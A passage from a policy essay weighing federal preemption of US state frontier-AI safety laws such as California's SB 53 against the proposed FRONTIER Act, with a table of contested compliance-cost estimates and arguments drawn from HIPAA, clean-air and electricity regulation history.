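HIPAA left lawyers and judges to work out which state laws it preempted. That method should work better for frontier AI than it did for health care, because a handful of well-funded companies would study three state laws, whereas thousands of hospitals each had to study dozens. One appeals court ruling on New York's law could settle the question for most of the industry. However, the ruling might take years, and developers would have to decide in the meantime what to publish and whom to hire as auditors.

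A federal official could answer faster but might not be neutral. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, and in December 2025 the president told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, so states would have good reason to doubt the Under Secretary's rulings. SB 53 has the opposite bias. McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the law as leaving room to align with future federal standards, but a California agency would decide how closely to align incident reporting.

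H.R. 1941, the 1999 medical privacy bill, had a better arrangement than either. It would have protected people who relied on official answers. An AI regulator would have so few state laws to compare that it could publish its first set of answers before the federal duties took effect.

### What state AI laws are said to cost

Several business groups and researchers have estimated the cost of state AI laws. The table gives estimates from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that studied Colorado's AI Act; Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce; and *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA, a technology trade association. The last two rows come from two 2025 pieces by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* and *How much might AI legislation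 cost in the US?*, the second of which reports a Commerce Department estimate.

| Source | Estimate | Rules covered |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute | About 40,000 jobs lost in Colorado in 2030 | Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 |
| Crenshaw and Richards | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP lost by 2030 | Colorado's rules, applied nationwide |
| CCIA | $600 billion gain to the federal budget over ten years from preemption | All state laws that target AI |
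| Rinehart | $2–6 million per firm over ten years | A California bill on automated decisions |
| Rinehart | 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies | A proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI |

Only the last estimate concerns frontier models, and it is for a federal rule. None of the estimates measures what differing state safety laws cost a developer.

The Chamber's figure comes from applying Colorado's requirements to the whole country, so it estimates the cost of a strict *uniform* law, not the cost of differences between state laws. The Common Sense Institute assumed that Colorado's act would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance and health care, and used an economic model to calculate the effect on jobs. Crenshaw and Richards, however, write that the institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity. If the true cost increase were 0.1%, the job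 losses would presumably be about a tenth as large.

The institute's separate figure for the technology sector is even more sensitive to its assumptions. The institute estimated that Colorado would have 764 fewer jobs by 2030 if venture capital fell by the most that one study linked to the European Union's data protection law. When it then assumed a cut of about the same percentage in the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, the estimated loss rose to 30,359 jobs.

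Crenshaw and Richards also report that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. Those costs are a real concern for a firm that uses AI to screen job applicants in several states, but SB 53 imposes no duties on such a firm.

CCIA's method is weaker still. Of its $600 billion estimate, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from economic growth. CCIA credited preemption with the entire 1.5% increase in GDP that the Penn Wharton Budget Model forecasts from AI by 2035. In effect, it assumed that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if state laws stayed in force. If those laws prevented only a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue from preemption would be $56 billion. The remaining $39 billion is based on the assumption that uniform rules would increase AI use at professional services firms by 20%.

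Rinehart is more candid, calling estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable", and one of his own seems to be ten times too high. California's official analysis put the cost of new privacy risk assessments at about $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each later year, or less than $800 million over ten years. Rinehart gives a ten-year value of $4–7 billion.

The Commerce Department's estimate is the most relevant to frontier developers. If 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend about 333 hours a year on quarterly reports. Trade groups called the estimate much too low. Rinehart asked three language models to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The head of a company that makes cryptocurrency payment tools thought the cost could reach $815,500 a year. Even if a developer with $500 million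 in revenue paid that much for entirely separate reports to each of three states, the total would be about 0.5% of its revenue. This excludes audits, which could cost much more, and any changes a state might require to the model itself.

Official figures for the state laws would help, but the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 estimates costs to public bodies, including an "unknown but potentially significant" sum for enforcing whistleblower protections. The App Association, a trade group that opposes a patchwork of state laws, told S&P Global that the laws' full economic impact "remains uncertain". That is fair, and the history of HIPAA suggests that nobody will measure the cost of variation between states unless a law requires companies to record it. Congress could require those records now, while fewer than ten companies would have to keep them.

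### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a single standard argue that AI is a national industry in a race with China. The policy researchers Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer wrote in *Lawfare* that a "growing patchwork of parochial regulatory policies" could undermine American innovation. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) adds that large companies can afford lawyers for every state while start-ups cannot, so state rules may protect the companies legislators wanted to restrain.

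A national standard can be strong. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how food manufacturers asked Congress to override state rules on nutrition labels around 1990. The George H. W. Bush administration was sceptical at first, but supported the change once legislators wrote tough federal rules and let the states enforce them. The FRONTIER Act offers a similar bargain. Companies are more likely to accept federal duties if they get relief from state ones, which a federal floor doesn't give them. That argument is worth taking seriously for anyone who wants Congress to regulate frontier AI soon, because Congress may not pass a law without a ceiling.

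State legislators Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues answered Frazier and Thierer in a joint letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*. They called the choice between a coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws a false one, because Congress was offering no federal law. That argument was strong against the 2025 moratorium but is weak against the FRONTIER Act. They also objected that Frazier and Thierer had not estimated the cost of regulation. They considered that cost trivial for trillion-dollar companies but gave no estimate of their own. Their point about China has held up better. China regulates AI more at the national level than the United States does, and its companies have still come close to catching up.

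The argument about start-ups applies mainly to laws like Colorado's. The three frontier laws impose their main duties only on large developers, and a company that builds products on someone else's model usually has no duties under them. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, goes further, saying in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. But he wrote before SB 53 took effect, so there had been little opportunity to collect such evidence.

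Just Security traces the White House's phrase "undue burdens" to court decisions on state laws that burden interstate commerce. In those cases, judges weigh the burden against the law's local benefits, but the White House's test mentions only the burden. Unless Congress added local benefits to the test, a judge could strike down a useful state rule because it slowed companies slightly.

### The case for a federal floor

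The Center for American Progress wants Congress to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and let states add further protections. Its report, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025), argues that nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI, so allowing several approaches improves the chance of finding one that works. It also argues that if state laws ever create serious conflicts, companies will press Congress to resolve them. Alvarez points out that technology companies opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them the preemption they now want, so they are partly responsible for the patchwork of state laws.

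The strongest evidence for this position is that the three frontier laws are similar enough for a developer to comply mostly by following the strictest. Bommasani and colleagues recommended roughly this approach, in which states try new policies but keep their laws compatible to reduce the burden on developers.

But the next state doesn't have to cooperate. CSIS finds that states still disagree on definitions and scope. New York's bill, as Fu and Phillips-Robins described it in 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. Two states with different ideas of what is unreasonable could each block a model that the other would allow. HIPAA's history is not very reassuring here, because no state privacy law could stop a hospital in another state from treating patients.

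Alvarez's report praises the Clean Air Act, but that example also supports a more limited kind of freedom, since states other than California can copy its car standards but not write their own. A similar rule for frontier AI would require Congress to pick the one state that could write its own rules. If it picked California, that state's choices would matter even more than they do now.

### The case for narrow or temporary preemption

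Bullock argues that nobody can divide responsibility for a new technology correctly in advance. Electricity came to American homes in the 1880s. Towns regulated it first, states took over from 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts struck down state attempts to regulate them. A law that fixed the division of responsibility in 1890 would have been useless once power lines crossed state borders.

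Bullock concludes from this history that Congress should first decide what to require, and then displace only state laws on the same subjects. If Congress passed transparency duties and whistleblower protections, for example, it would override the parts of SB 53 on those subjects but not state laws on self-driving cars. Bullock also wants preemption to expire, and suggests two years because even three may be too long for AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise favour limited federal steps and a preemption boundary that Congress revisits.

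By these standards, the FRONTIER Act does well on subject matter, since its preemption covers roughly what its duties cover. It does badly on duration because the preemption never expires. The preemption also protects some companies that have no federal duties.

They also argue that complaints about a single strict state give Congress reason to step in when the state's rule is out of line with others, badly designed, and likely to become the national standard in practice. SB 53 meets only the last condition, because a framework published for California is available to everyone and two other states have passed similar laws. Illinois's audit requirement is more unusual, but Congress can hardly call it excessive while considering stricter audits of its own.

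Temporary preemption has a practical weakness because federal rules take time to start. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year to publish their first frameworks. If preemption began when the act passed and ended two years later, Congress would have only about one year of experience with the federal rules, and developers would have had little time to adjust to them before state laws returned. A better design would start the two years when the federal duties take effect and leave state laws in force until then.

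Bullock concedes that if Congress waits, states may pass bad laws, and early rules can be hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to them. But he expects bad state laws to strengthen the case for overriding them, as Colorado's act did before it took effect. That would help Congress more than it would help companies that have already paid to comply.

### Would ordinary law fill the gap?

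Most proposals for preemption would spare laws "of general applicability", such as negligence and consumer protection law, which apply to every industry. Just Security warns that this may preserve less than it seems to. AI companies oppose new laws by saying that existing law already covers them, then argue, when sued under existing law, that it was never meant for AI.

In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, families rely on product liability and negligence. The developers reply that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. If courts accept both arguments and Congress has barred states from passing laws specifically about AI, the families may have no claim.

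Emily Byrne's case suggests that the danger is real even in an old and heavily regulated field. Connecticut's courts took more than a decade to confirm that patients like her had a claim, and courts would have less precedent to guide them on chatbots. Still, the developers have only made these arguments, and judges may reject them.

A state legislature could remove the doubt by declaring that product liability law applies to chatbots. But such a statute would single out AI, so a federal preemption clause that exempted only general laws might still override it. Just Security raises a similar difficulty about state laws that require employers to check automated hiring tools for bias. These laws have a general purpose, preventing discrimination, but their text is about AI, and the White House's recommendations give no guidance on whether purpose or text matters.

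Congress could avoid this by also sparing state laws that explain how existing duties apply to AI. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Texas passed one in 2025 that confirms its antidiscrimination law covers AI systems. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause already allows most such laws. The White House's approach would put them at much greater risk without creating federal safety duties for frontier developers in return.
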